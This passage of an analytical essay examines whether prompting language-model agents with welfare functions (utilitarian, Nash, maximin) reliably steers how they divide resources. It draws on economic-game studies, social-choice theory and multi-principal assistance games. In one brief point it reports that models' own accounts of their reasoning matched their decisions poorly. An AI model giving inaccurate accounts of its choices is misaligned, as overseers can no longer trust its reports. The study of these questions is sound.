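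The estimated weights also depended on the game. For a profile defined to value only the environment, the intended environmental weight was 1. The average estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool resource dilemma. Restraint in that last game can increase a player's own earnings as well as protect the resource, so the two motives may be harder to tell apart.

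### Why the one-shot tests predicted play poorly

The gap between the one-shot tests and the games was clearest when the models had no profile. In the tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and the other person's, but in every game the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. The environment also mattered less in the games than in the tests.

The need to plan ahead can't explain all of this. Abels and colleagues used the values from the one-shot tests to predict choices in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for, and the models still kept more for themselves than predicted. Uncertainty about the partner probably doesn't explain the rest, because the prompt stated the partner's rule.

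The final round of the public goods game is close to a dictator game, because the model gives up tokens to benefit its partner. So the difference may come from how the model interprets the situation. It may associate a repeated game with trying to win, or treat a partner that follows a fixed rule as a program whose earnings don't matter. Earlier rounds may also affect how it treats the partner. These explanations are guesses, but presenting the same final-round choice as an ordinary division between two people would be an easy test of the first two.

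Play in one game was a better predictor of play in another. For most weights, estimates from two different games correlated about as strongly with each other as with the intended values. The researchers also used the whole model fitted to one game, including the five behavioural parameters, to predict choices in another without adjusting it. They compared these predictions with a benchmark that assumed the agent would act on its profile perfectly.

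The transferred model usually predicted the chosen action at least as well as the benchmark. It did better in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma, and where it did worse in other transfers, the difference was small. It also assigned higher probability to the observed choices in every transfer, though this is less impressive because the benchmark assigned almost no probability to mistakes. Predictions of the resulting payoffs and environmental outcomes were more mixed, improving in every transfer from the collective-risk dilemma but getting worse in every transfer from the common-pool resource dilemma to the public goods game.

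It's unclear how much of this success comes from stable values. The transferred model carries over both the values and the tendency to make certain mistakes, while the benchmark includes no mistakes. A fairer benchmark would combine the intended values with the behavioural parameters from the first game. Abels and colleagues ran a similar comparison within a single game, and estimating the values still improved predictions. This suggests at least some departures from the profiles are systematic.

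Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, since different assumptions about mistakes could produce different values. But if a deployed agent will negotiate or share a resource over several rounds, testing it in a similar game is likely to be more informative than giving it a set of one-shot choices.

### Two agents with different welfare functions

Better steering would not solve every problem. Suppose that two agents act for two people, and both follow their specified functions perfectly. One is utilitarian and the other uses maximin. They must agree on a plan:

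| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Plan Y | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| No agreement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The utilitarian agent proposes X and the maximin agent proposes Y. If both insist, they get (1, 1), which both functions rank last.

Either agent would give way if it knew that the other was going to insist, but it may not know. Suppose the agents choose simultaneously and get nothing better than (1, 1) unless their choices match. A utilitarian agent that maximises the expected total should insist on X if it thinks the other has more than a 44 percent chance of choosing X. A maximin agent that maximises the expected lowest level should insist on Y if it thinks the other has more than a 43 percent chance of choosing Y. Both can therefore insist even when each thinks the other will probably insist too.

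The labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" don't reliably predict whether two agents will conflict either. X and Y tie at a rho of about −2.25, so an agent with rho = −2 prefers the same option as the utilitarian agent and disagrees with an agent with rho = −3, even though both rho values are strongly egalitarian.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) describe normative disagreement, which arises when independently trained agents optimise inconsistent welfare functions and several good agreements favour different parties. Welfare functions can still rule out some proposals. In their example, no impartial welfare function would favour payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10). But competing proposals can each have a reasonable principle behind them.

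Their experiments used small reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, not language models. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between two concerts. Their payoffs are (4, 1) if both choose the first, (2, 2) if both choose the second and (0, 0) if they choose differently. The first concert is better under total welfare, and the second is better under maximin. The two are equal under Nash welfare, which multiplies the payoffs, but a shared coin flip between them is better than either because its expected payoffs of (3, 1.5) have a higher product.

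The researchers trained agents in pairs and then matched them with agents from other pairs. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the new pairs usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, performance fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. Even under a training method that didn't specify a welfare function, agents from separate runs of the concert game settled on different outcomes and then clashed. Models prompted without a welfare function may have the same problem if their defaults differ.

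### Agents that accept more than one function

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive agent, which has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If its partner seems to be following a different function, the agent picks again from its own set. It punishes the partner only for behaviour that looks like cheating.

The test was a game where two players move around a grid collecting coins. Some coins can be collected only by both players together. Collecting these produces the highest total reward but favours one player. Under an inequality-averse function, the less favoured player can sometimes take a different coin alone. In the table, a score of 1 is the best possible result under one of the two functions, and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate. The rows show what one player accepts, and the columns show what the other does.

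| | Utilitarian only | Inequality-averse only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scored 0.12. Making one of its agents flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

The same two functions scored 0.92 when the players swapped them. The 0.12 probably comes from giving the utilitarian function to the favoured player, which sees its partner taking coins alone, treats this as cheating and punishes it. With the functions swapped, the favoured player would tolerate its partner taking coins alone, but the partner, now utilitarian, doesn't try to. Disagreement may therefore do the most damage when each agent's principle favours that agent.

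An agent that accepts either welfare function will end up following the inequality-averse one if its partner accepts nothing else. A principal who would lose from that has a reason to deploy a stubborn agent, but if both principals do so, the agents fail to agree. The principals could avoid this by choosing a function together before deployment, or at least agreeing on a rule for breaking ties.

Agents that share a welfare function might still disagree about an allocation. Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's rewards, but real agents often have to estimate them. In the 100-unit example, a maximin agent that estimates A's conversion rate at 3 proposes 25 units for A, while one that estimates it at 2 proposes 33. An observer could mistake this factual disagreement for one about fairness.

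### Deliberation and shared rules

Discussion might help agents agree, but it could also move them away from the values specified in their prompts. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in groups of two or three. After six rounds, each copy privately rated how acceptable the proposed action was on a scale from 1 to 7. The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

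The groups were more willing than single models to accept directly harming one person to benefit more people. In these dilemmas, group discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.8. It made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch. All six models showed the overall effect, though GPT-4.1 showed it clearly only in groups of three.

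"Utilitarian" is a slightly misleading name for this shift. A separate questionnaire measured both willingness to cause harm for a greater good and impartial concern for everyone. A utilitarian should score highly on both, but for every model, the estimated effects of discussion on the two have opposite signs. The direction of the signs is uncertain, because the paper's text reports an overall increase in impartial concern while its table gives negative estimates for five of the six models. In either case, the groups weren't simply moving towards maximising total welfare.

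Discussion may not make a group more utilitarian when it divides a budget. Keshmirian and colleagues cite an experiment in which discussion made people's allocations of limited resources more favourable to the worst-off. Their own prompts did not specify a welfare function. A direct test could give several copies of a model the 100-unit problem with rho = −1 and compare their answers before and after a discussion.

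Agents have less to discuss when they share a rule. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the same list of rules, called a constitution. The agents, all running on GPT-OSS-120B, gathered resources on a small grid for two team projects. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so the agents had a reason to sabotage each other.

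| Rules in the prompt | Stability score | Share of projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Compete and sabotage | 0.000 | 26% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% |
| Rules written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.332 | 51% |
| Rules found by automated search | 0.556 | 91% |

The best set of rules was much more concrete than the others. Its top priority was to deposit resources immediately, and agents following it spent under 1 percent of their actions on social activity, compared with 62 percent under the "helpful, harmless and honest" rules. This fits the earlier finding that a decision rule steers a model better than a role or a word naming a value.

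The stability score is half of productivity, plus 0.3 times the survival rate, minus 0.2 times the amount of conflict. Kumar and colleagues include survival partly out of concern for the worst-off. But the simulation always eliminates four of the six agents, so the survival rate can't exceed one-third, and every set of rules except the competitive one reached that limit. The score differences between those three sets therefore come almost entirely from productivity. The researchers also evaluated the rules in the same environment the search had optimised them for. The search found a good way to finish these projects, but it didn't show that the agents would share the results fairly or follow the rules in other environments.

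### What people expect of a model acting for them

People may judge a division of money differently when a language model makes it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate how appropriate 11 ways of splitting £10 were in a dictator game. Half rated splits made by a person, and half rated splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants earned a bonus for guessing the most common rating, so the results measure what people think others consider appropriate.

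People rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice in both cases. But they rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when a model made them. The equal split's rating fell by about 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. Only the three splits that gave the recipient £8 or more showed no significant difference. People may therefore rate a model's choice as less appropriate even when it divides the money exactly as its principal would have. Since even the equal split lost approval, part of the objection seems to be to the delegation itself, which better steering wouldn't fix.

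People were more comfortable with a model turning down an offer. In a second experiment, with 1,505 people in the US, Niszczota and Antoniou used the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Participants did not rate a rejection as significantly less appropriate when it came from a model acting for someone. They considered it more appropriate for a person to reject an offer when a model had made it, but the difference was significant only for offers of more than half. This is strange, because a person has the least reason to refuse those offers. Perhaps people are suspicious of overly generous offers from a machine.

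These ratings measure norms, so they don't show how often people would reject an offer. But Niszczota and Antoniou cite earlier experiments in which people demanded more from a language model than from a person. Every accepted split of £10 has the same total payoff, and a rejected one pays nothing, so a utilitarian agent should make whichever offer is most likely to be accepted. If people demand more from models, that offer could depend on whether the recipient knows a model made it, even if the agent's welfare function is fixed.

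## What a welfare function leaves unspecified

Even if an agent told to maximise W at rho = −1 always did so, the instruction still wouldn't determine an allocation. Someone would have to decide whose levels go into W, how to measure them, over what period, and whether to judge a gamble by people's prospects or by its results. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model's objective to an incomplete contract, which can't cover every situation that might arise. Most tests of welfare functions hide this problem because the experimenter fills the gaps by listing the people and stating how much each gains.

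Even a complete list of people may not be enough to apply a welfare function without also specifying whether to compare individuals or teams. For example, an agent might divide 100 hours of machine time between a team of nine and a team of one, with each person getting 1 unit of welfare per hour. Maximin over individuals gives everyone 10 hours, so the larger team gets 90. Maximin over team totals gives each team 50 hours, which is about 5.6 per person in the larger team and 50 for the person working alone. The instruction "Give priority to whichever team is worse off" could mean either rule.

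### Scales and zero points

In the 100-unit example, A's and B's welfare are on the same scale. Rescaling only one person's welfare can change the utilitarian and maximin answers. It doesn't change the Nash answer, because it multiplies the product of their welfare levels by the same number for every division.

Other changes of scale affect the functions differently. The table shows how many units A gets:

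| Change to the recorded welfare levels | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Multiply B's levels by 4 | 0 | 50 | 57 |
| Add 60 to A's levels | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Add 60 to both people's levels | 100 | 70 | 25 |
| Take the square root of both people's levels | 75 | 50 | 25 |

The utilitarian rule requires gains to be comparable between people, but it doesn't matter where each person's scale starts. Maximin requires levels to be comparable, but changing the scales doesn't affect its choice as long as the order of levels across people stays the same. Nash welfare doesn't require a common unit, but it requires a meaningful zero for each person. In a negotiation, zero could be what each side would have without a deal. It's much less clear what zero should be when an agent divides a training budget, so a prompt that specifies Nash welfare has to define it.

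Whether a common unit of welfare exists is an old dispute. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparisons between people by using the economist Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If every such increase has the same value, an agent could in principle add them up. One worry is that a person who notices finer differences would then count for more, even if their life goes no better or worse than anyone else's.

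### What rankings cannot supply

An agent could try to avoid the problem by asking people only to rank the options. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), examines what is possible with that information. He uses "social welfare function" for something different from W, a rule that takes everyone's rankings and returns one ranking for the group. He sets five conditions:

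- The rule works for a wide range of possible rankings.
- If an option rises or stays put in everyone's ranking and nothing else changes, it doesn't lose its place above another option.
- The choice among some options depends only on how people rank those options.
- The rule doesn't fix the order of any two options regardless of what people want.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proves that, with at least three options that people may rank in any order, no rule meets all five conditions and always returns a consistent ranking. For the case of two people, he shows that if the rule followed one person's preference over the other's on any pair of options, consistency would force it to do the same on every pair. That person would be a dictator, which the conditions forbid, so the rule must rank two options as equal whenever the two people disagree about them. Now suppose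 one person ranks the options X, Y, Z and the other ranks them Z, X, Y. Both prefer X to Y, so the rule ranks X above Y. They disagree about Y and Z, so it ranks those two as equal, which puts X above Z. But they also disagree about X and Z, so the rule must rank those two as equal, which is a contradiction.

The third condition rules out scoring candidates by their rank. Arrow describes a club where three voters rank four candidates, with 4 points for a first place down to 1 for a last. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w and the third ranks them z, w, x, y, so x wins with 10 points against 8 for z. If y drops out, x and z tie, although every voter prefers x to y. The points depend on which other candidates are standing, even though they look a bit like strengths of preference.

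Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out maximin or Nash welfare, because W uses welfare levels instead of rankings. Arrow himself restates the theorem as a result about what happens without comparisons between people. A prompt therefore can't avoid the question of scales by telling an agent to "respect everyone's rankings".

Another reason the 100-unit example avoids Arrow's problem is that it has only one good. If everyone wants more of that good, each person can rank the divisions in only one way, and Arrow notes that many rules then satisfy his conditions. He doubts that conclusions about one good apply to a world with several, because comparing totals of several goods requires a standard of value. An agent that passes every test with 100 identical units may therefore still have no instruction for dividing machine time, travel money and leave among people who value them differently.

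Arrow also gives a case where knowing everyone's tastes doesn't settle how to divide goods fairly. A group agrees on a fair division in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread than the others. Then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thinks the wine-lovers should not now get more than an equal share of the bread, because he doesn't want tastes for things nobody can have to affect the division, but he calls this a value judgment.

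*The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen's Nobel lecture (1999), explains how economists ended up with so little information to work with. Utilitarians compared different people's gains and losses but ignored how welfare was distributed. From the 1930s, Robbins and others persuaded economists that such comparisons had no scientific basis. That left the Pareto criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if it benefits at least one person and harms nobody. In the 100-unit example, this criterion can't rank any complete division above another, because every unit A gains is one B loses.

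Sen responded by asking which rules become possible as more information becomes available. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on his award credits him with showing how different assumptions about comparability affect the chances of finding a consistent rule without a dictator. A complete specification would therefore name both the function and the information it uses, such as "compare levels, measured by hours of useful work completed".

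### Before or after chance resolves

An agent often has to choose between gambles, because it doesn't know how much a course will help or whether a machine will break down. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argues that society's value for an outcome must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. His theorem derives this from three premises: each person values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the values of its results, society does the same, and society agrees whenever everyone prefers one gamble to another or is indifferent between them. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so treating everyone equally still requires a common scale for their utilities.

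Choices under uncertainty give a reason to favour a sum. For example, one option might give two people welfare levels of (4, 4) for certain, while the other is a fair coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9). Each person expects 5 from the coin flip, so if the levels measure how they value gambles, both prefer it. Its total is also higher, at 10 against 8. But an agent that averages the Nash products would overrule their unanimous preference and choose the certain option, which scores 16 against 9 for the coin flip. An agent that averages the minimums would do the same, because the certain option scores 4 against 1.

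The agent could instead calculate each person's expected level before applying W. The coin flip then becomes (5, 5), and all three functions rank it first. "Maximise maximin welfare" allows either order of calculation, and here the order reverses the choice. Applying maximin to expected levels respects the unanimous preference but violates Harsanyi's second premise, because society's value for a gamble is no longer the average of its values for the results.

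Diamond (1967), in a comment on *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, objects to that premise. Suppose two people have equal claims to one indivisible item. Giving it to A produces levels of (1, 0), and giving it to B produces (0, 1). The sum is 1 either way, and so is the expected sum from a coin flip. Yet the coin flip seems fairer, since it gives both people a chance. No ranking that satisfies the second premise can place the coin flip above both direct allocations, because the average of two equal values can't be higher than either of them. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces this criticism from Diamond to a 1970 book by Sen, and notes that Harsanyi responded in 1975.

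Diamond's objection seems strong, but a rule that favours the coin flip must also take account of the chance B already had. Once the coin has chosen A, the agent again faces a choice between giving A the item and flipping a coin. If it considers only the options ahead, it will flip again for the same reason. Someone who later checks only the final levels can't tell from a single case whether A won a fair draw or the agent always favours A.

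The choice of period raises the same issue, even when outcomes are certain. Suppose one schedule gives A and B welfare levels of (9, 1) this week and (1, 9) next week, while another gives them (4, 4) both weeks. Maximin applied week by week chooses the second schedule, because its minimum each week is 4 rather than 1. Applied to two-week totals, maximin chooses the first, because each person gets 10 rather than 8. The longer period is probably right for machine time if people can save up their work, but probably wrong for food.

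### Need, desert and rights

Sen objects that the utilitarian sum gives less to someone who enjoys income less because of a handicap. In the 100-unit example, that person could be B, who gets nothing under utilitarian welfare and 75 units under maximin. A low rho therefore takes account of one kind of need. But it would also give B 75 units if B's conversion rate were low because B never attended the training, since the function depends only on the rate and not on its cause.

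Desert, which mattered to the MBA students in Preuss and colleagues' experiment, is harder to include because W depends only on final levels. A principal could add weights to W. If B's weight is twice A's, weighted Nash welfare is 3x × (100 − x)², and maximising it reduces A's share from 50 to about 33. The principal then has to justify the factor of 2 on grounds outside the function.

Rights can conflict with W even when everybody's welfare level is known. Suppose an agent can send Ana, Ben or nobody to a workshop. Ana would most like nobody to go, then herself, then Ben. Ben would most like Ana to go, then himself, then nobody.

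| Outcome | Ana's level | Ben's level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes | 3 | 1 |
| Ana goes | 2 | 3 |
| Ben goes | 1 | 2 |

Every function in the power-mean family, including utilitarian, Nash and maximin welfare, ranks Ana going highest. But if people have the right to decide whether they attend, Ana chooses "nobody" over going herself, and Ben chooses going himself over "nobody". So Ben goes, which both of them like less than Ana going. This illustrates Sen's impossibility of a Paretian liberal. *Solomonic judgment vs sophists economists and calculators* explains that we can't always apply the Pareto criterion and also let each person decide at least one personal matter.

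One way out is to ignore Ana's feelings about whether Ben attends, on the grounds that his attendance is none of her business. Arrow discusses this kind of exclusion and points out that a landowner's dislike of factory smoke and a dislike of other people's religion have the same form. Deciding which of them counts is a value judgment. A principal who wants rights respected could also state them as constraints, such as "never assign anyone who declines", and accept that W will sometimes be lower.

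### One agent with several principals

So far, we have taken the welfare levels as given. If the agent has to learn them from the people it serves, those people may have reasons to mislead it.

In an assistance game, an agent acts for one person without knowing that person's payoffs, and learns about them from the person's behaviour. Both want the same result, so the person has an incentive to be informative. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people with different payoffs. In one version, each person demonstrates what they like, and the agent estimates everyone's payoffs, combines them with a given welfare function W and acts to maximise the result. The agent's goal then differs from each person's, so a person can gain by exaggerating their preferences.

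Fickinger and colleagues draw on a theorem by Gibbard about voting. When people care much less about the demonstrations they give than about what the agent does afterwards, a deterministic method always gives everyone a best strategy, whatever the others do, only if it is limited to two outcomes or lets a single person decide. In a small simulated grid, one person's best demonstration was honest when the other person's goals overlapped with theirs, but a misleading demonstration did better when the goals didn't overlap.

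The proposed remedy is to make people give up some of their own payoff when they lie. Suppose a person gets 0.5 from option X, 0.4 from Y and 0.1 from Z, and expects the agent to choose Z unless they pretend to like Y best. If the agent acts once, they gain 0.3 by pretending. But if they also receive the payoff of every option they demonstrate, they lose 0.1 each time they demonstrate Y instead of X, so they lose overall if the lie takes more than three demonstrations. If the agent goes on to make a thousand such choices, however, they gain 300 from the lie, before subtracting what they lose in the demonstrations.

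In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) call a game "collegial" when people earn a large enough fraction of the rewards through their own actions, and show that these actions then reveal people's preferences. Many real deployments would probably fail this condition, because most people deploy an agent to do most of the work.

Even honest demonstrations may not reveal which option has the highest total value. Suppose one person values X, Y and Z at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Their favourites, X and Z, each total 0.6, while Y totals 0.8. An agent that sees only favourites has no reason to choose Y. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the agent refuse to carry out an option that a person has already chosen, which pushes people to reveal the rest of their ranking. They prove that, with M options, the best possible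 total is then at most on the order of √(M log M) times the total the agent achieves. Some loss remains because a ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than the next.

They also assume that each person's values for the options add up to 1. This looks like a neutral way to give everyone the same influence, but it can decide the outcome:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
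| Person 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the agent rescales each person's values to add up to 1, X has the highest total, about 0.91 to Y's 0.59. If it rescales them so that each person's favourite is worth 1, Y has the highest total, 1.1 to X's 1. The first method gives person 2 less influence because they like two options. Both methods put people on a common scale, and an instruction to maximise the sum doesn't specify which to use.

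### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's weighted sum also depends on people agreeing about probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what happens when they don't. In the paper's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

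An even split gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Both prefer a policy that in effect bets on the colour, giving the whole cake to Alice if it's red and to Bob if it's green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. An agent that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out this policy, because if the weights are roughly equal it always splits the cake, and if they are unequal enough it favours the same person whatever the colour.

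Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy, one that can't improve any principal's prospects without worsening another's, has to shift the weights. After each observation, the agent multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to the observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 before rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 20. If Alice had also given a second observation nine times the probability Bob did, the ratio would go from 9:1 to 81:1. When the principals have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

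Once the cake arrives, one person has 30 and the other has 0, whichever colour it is. The split would have given a total of 40 instead of 30 and a minimum of 20 instead of 0, so every function in the power-mean family ranks the split higher. Alice and Bob both preferred the bet only because they disagreed about the colour, and at most one of them can be right.

Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe a conflict between two criteria for social choice under uncertainty. The ex ante criterion respects people's unanimous preferences before the uncertainty resolves, while the ex post criterion respects their unanimous preferences over the results and adds a decision rule for society. Both can hold when the probabilities are given, but not in general when people have their own probabilities. An agent therefore needs to be told whose beliefs to use as well as whose welfare to count.

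Shifting weights make more sense for some principals than others. Critch and Russell have in mind companies or nations that might share one AI system instead of racing to build their own, and a policy that each side expects to gain from could help them agree. Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. It would be strange for an agent dividing a training budget among employees to give someone less because they had wrongly predicted next year's sales. Using the best available forecast for everyone seems more sensible, even though some employees would prefer a different policy based on their own forecasts.

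### Separate budgets

Several agents can produce a result that none of them would choose, even if they share a welfare function and agree about every fact. Suppose one agent has 100 units of a resource to divide between two people, another has 20 units to divide between two others, and each person's welfare equals the number of units they receive. If both agents follow maximin, the first gives each of its two people 50 units and the second gives each of its two people 10. Maximin over all four people would give everyone 30, which requires moving 40 units from the first budget to the second.

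Both agents would pass a dictator test, but the lowest level among the four people is 10 when it could be 30. Nash welfare over all four is also higher at 30 each, with a product of 810,000 against 250,000. The utilitarian rule ranks the two outcomes equally because both total 120, but it would favour a transfer to the second group if someone there had a higher conversion rate than anyone in the first. Stanczak and colleagues describe a similar gap between local alignment, where a system does what its operator asks, and global alignment with the interests of society.

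If nobody can move units between the budgets, these agents are already doing as well as they can. The person who set the budgets made the more important distributive decision, perhaps without thinking of it as one. The instruction "maximise the lowest welfare level" doesn't specify whether an agent should ask for a transfer, or whether it may give units to people outside its own group.

When the groups overlap, the agents can do better without any transfer. Suppose the first agent divides 100 units between P and Q, and the second divides 20 between P and R. If each looks only at its own budget, P ends up with 60, Q with 50 and R with 10. If the second agent counts the 50 units that P already has, it gives all 20 to R, and the lowest level rises from 10 to 20. To do this, the second agent must be told that a person's welfare level includes what they get from elsewhere, and it must know what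 P gets elsewhere, which P may not want to share.

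## What steering failures imply for agents that allocate among people

A manager who writes "give priority to whoever is worst off" into an agent's prompt probably thinks that this settles how the agent will divide things. The evidence on prompts suggests an argument against that:

1. An agent that divides resources among people acts on some trade-off between them.
2. Deployers mostly set that trade-off through the prompt.
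3. Prompts do not reliably fix it.
4. The agent's own account of its choices does not reveal when the prompt has missed.
5. So a prompt alone is not enough to specify distributive values.

The argument also requires the unstated premise that an instruction counts as a specification only if the deployer can rely on it or would at least notice when it fails.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is true in a weak sense, which is all the argument needs. Any division favours some people over others, whether or not anyone thought about it, so a prompt can determine who waits without stating a welfare function. Suppose a support agent is told to close as many tickets as possible, and two tickets are waiting, one that needs 10 minutes of work and one that needs 50. If the agent takes the short ticket first, the customers get their answers after 10 and 60 minutes. If it takes the long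 one first, they get them after 50 and 60 minutes. But if a new 10-minute ticket arrives every 10 minutes and the agent always takes the shortest one, the customer with the long ticket never gets an answer.

An agent often has no stable welfare function behind its choices. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred (45, 45, 45) to (52, 48, 51), a ranking that no function in the power-mean family produces. Such an agent is harder for a deployer to correct because it has no fixed rho to adjust for.

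There is little evidence for the second premise. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, notes that businesses building on Claude typically give it instructions in the system prompt. The prompt is therefore the obvious place to specify a welfare function, but this doesn't show what people write there. Many deployers probably write nothing about trade-offs and get the model's default. Even if "mostly" is wrong, the argument still applies to every deployment that relies on a prompt.

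The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is too strong as worded. The 2024 models in Hosseini and Khanna's study often missed maximin when they had to construct an allocation, and several 2025 models shifted their trade-offs between diagnostic errors by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. But models in *EconEvals* nearly always followed a stated interest rate, and GPT-5.4 closely followed stated cost ratios in triage. None of these numerical tests involved dividing anything among people, so any conclusion about rho drawn from them, favorable or unfavorable, is an extrapolation.

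Prompts have failed often enough, in tests similar enough to allocation, that nobody should assume a new one works. A deployer therefore has to test a prompt before relying on it. These failures don't show that a prompt can't specify distributive values.

The best evidence for the fourth premise is that reported costs matched decisions poorly in the diagnosis test. But GPT-4o's written reasoning did expose its error in the maximin problem with four goods, so an agent's account can sometimes reveal an error, though it can't rule one out. Anyone who knows the conversion rates can also compare the agent's division with the correct one. The fourth premise therefore rules out only the easiest check, which is to rely on the agent's own account.

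### Objections and replies

**Newer models may follow instructions better.** They probably do, so the third premise may not stay true for long. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test suite that OpenAI now uses to measure how well its models follow its published rules. But following rules in general isn't quite the skill steering needs. The two Claude models in the triage test moved in the instructed direction but adjusted too little.

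Replacing an agent's model can also change its behaviour, even if its prompt stays the same. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on a newer model, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. An allocator that changes models this way may get better or worse at following its welfare function, and its deployer won't know which without testing it again.

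**Laboratory divisions are stylised.** This weakens the third premise in both directions. Real allocations are harder because the agent usually has to estimate how much each person would benefit, but they may also be easier because a familiar task comes with conventions that an abstract division of 100 units lacks. Abels and colleagues found that one-shot tests predicted play in longer games poorly, so a pass in the laboratory is weak evidence too. The sensible response is to test the agent on the kind of division it will make.

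**People are inconsistent too.** In the pirate study, rephrasing the question changed people's judgments far more than it changed GPT-5.6-Terra's. If consistency were the only standard, some models might already do better than the people they replace.

The bigger difference is that a model's errors are likely to be correlated. If 100 managers each divide 100 units between a person of type A and a person of type B, and their errors are independent and typically 15 units in either direction, the errors mostly cancel and the average is around 1.5 units. If one model makes all 100 divisions and always gives A 15 units too many, the average error is still 15 units, and every person of type B loses out. A consistent error is easier to find, though, and only has to be corrected once.

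If the deployer can state welfare as numbers, a solver can do the optimising. This seems the best answer to the argument, and it greatly weakens the third premise. But the language model may still supply the estimates, and somebody still has to choose the welfare function.

Moulin's radio examples make it plausible that fairness depends on context. This is mainly an objection to training a single social welfare function into every model, because a deployer can specify maximin for emergency supplies and something closer to utilitarian welfare for machine time.

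A harder objection is that the agent should judge each case for itself. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. But it says rules make the most sense when errors would be serious enough that people need to predict and evaluate the behaviour, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the agent. An agent that repeatedly divides a budget among people who each want more of it could easily meet all three conditions. The case for judgment is stronger for a one-off division with unusual facts.

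### An allocator that follows any instruction

Better steering has a downside, because an agent that follows every specified function perfectly will also follow one that a deployer chose to favour friends, punish critics or keep most of the money.

Suppose an operator wants to favour A in the 100-unit example and gives A nine times B's weight in Nash welfare. A fully steerable agent gives A 90 units and B 10, which is the correct split under that function. An agent that moves only 60 percent of the way from an even split gives A 74 units, which protects B a little. But if an operator specifies maximin, the same agent gives A 35 units instead of the correct 25. Poor steerability is a poor safeguard because it weakens the effect of good and bad instructions alike.

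Partiality is objectionable in roles that people expect to be impartial, such as assessing claims for a public benefit. But an agent that negotiates for a client is supposed to favour the client, and a company can reasonably spend its own training budget on its own staff.

Rho is rarely the source of partiality. Every unweighted function in the power-mean family treats people alike, so swapping two people's circumstances swaps their shares. Favouritism has to come from the weights, the list of people who count, or the recorded conversion rates. The last two are easy to overlook. Leaving one person out of a maximin problem can more than double someone else's share, even when the principle stays the same.

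A reasonable limit on steering would therefore let the deployer set rho but restrict the other choices. The agent could refuse to leave out anyone whom the resource is meant for, and require a stated reason for unequal weights. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, suggest that regulators might require agents that allocate benefits to treat people the same whatever their identity. This is easy to test in part, by swapping the names in a problem and checking whether the shares follow the circumstances or the names. But the test can miss a conversion rate that stands in for identity. If the operator lowers the rate for everyone in one postcode, the agent passes the name test and still disfavours them.

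### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave, and both leave most choices of this kind to whoever deploys the model.

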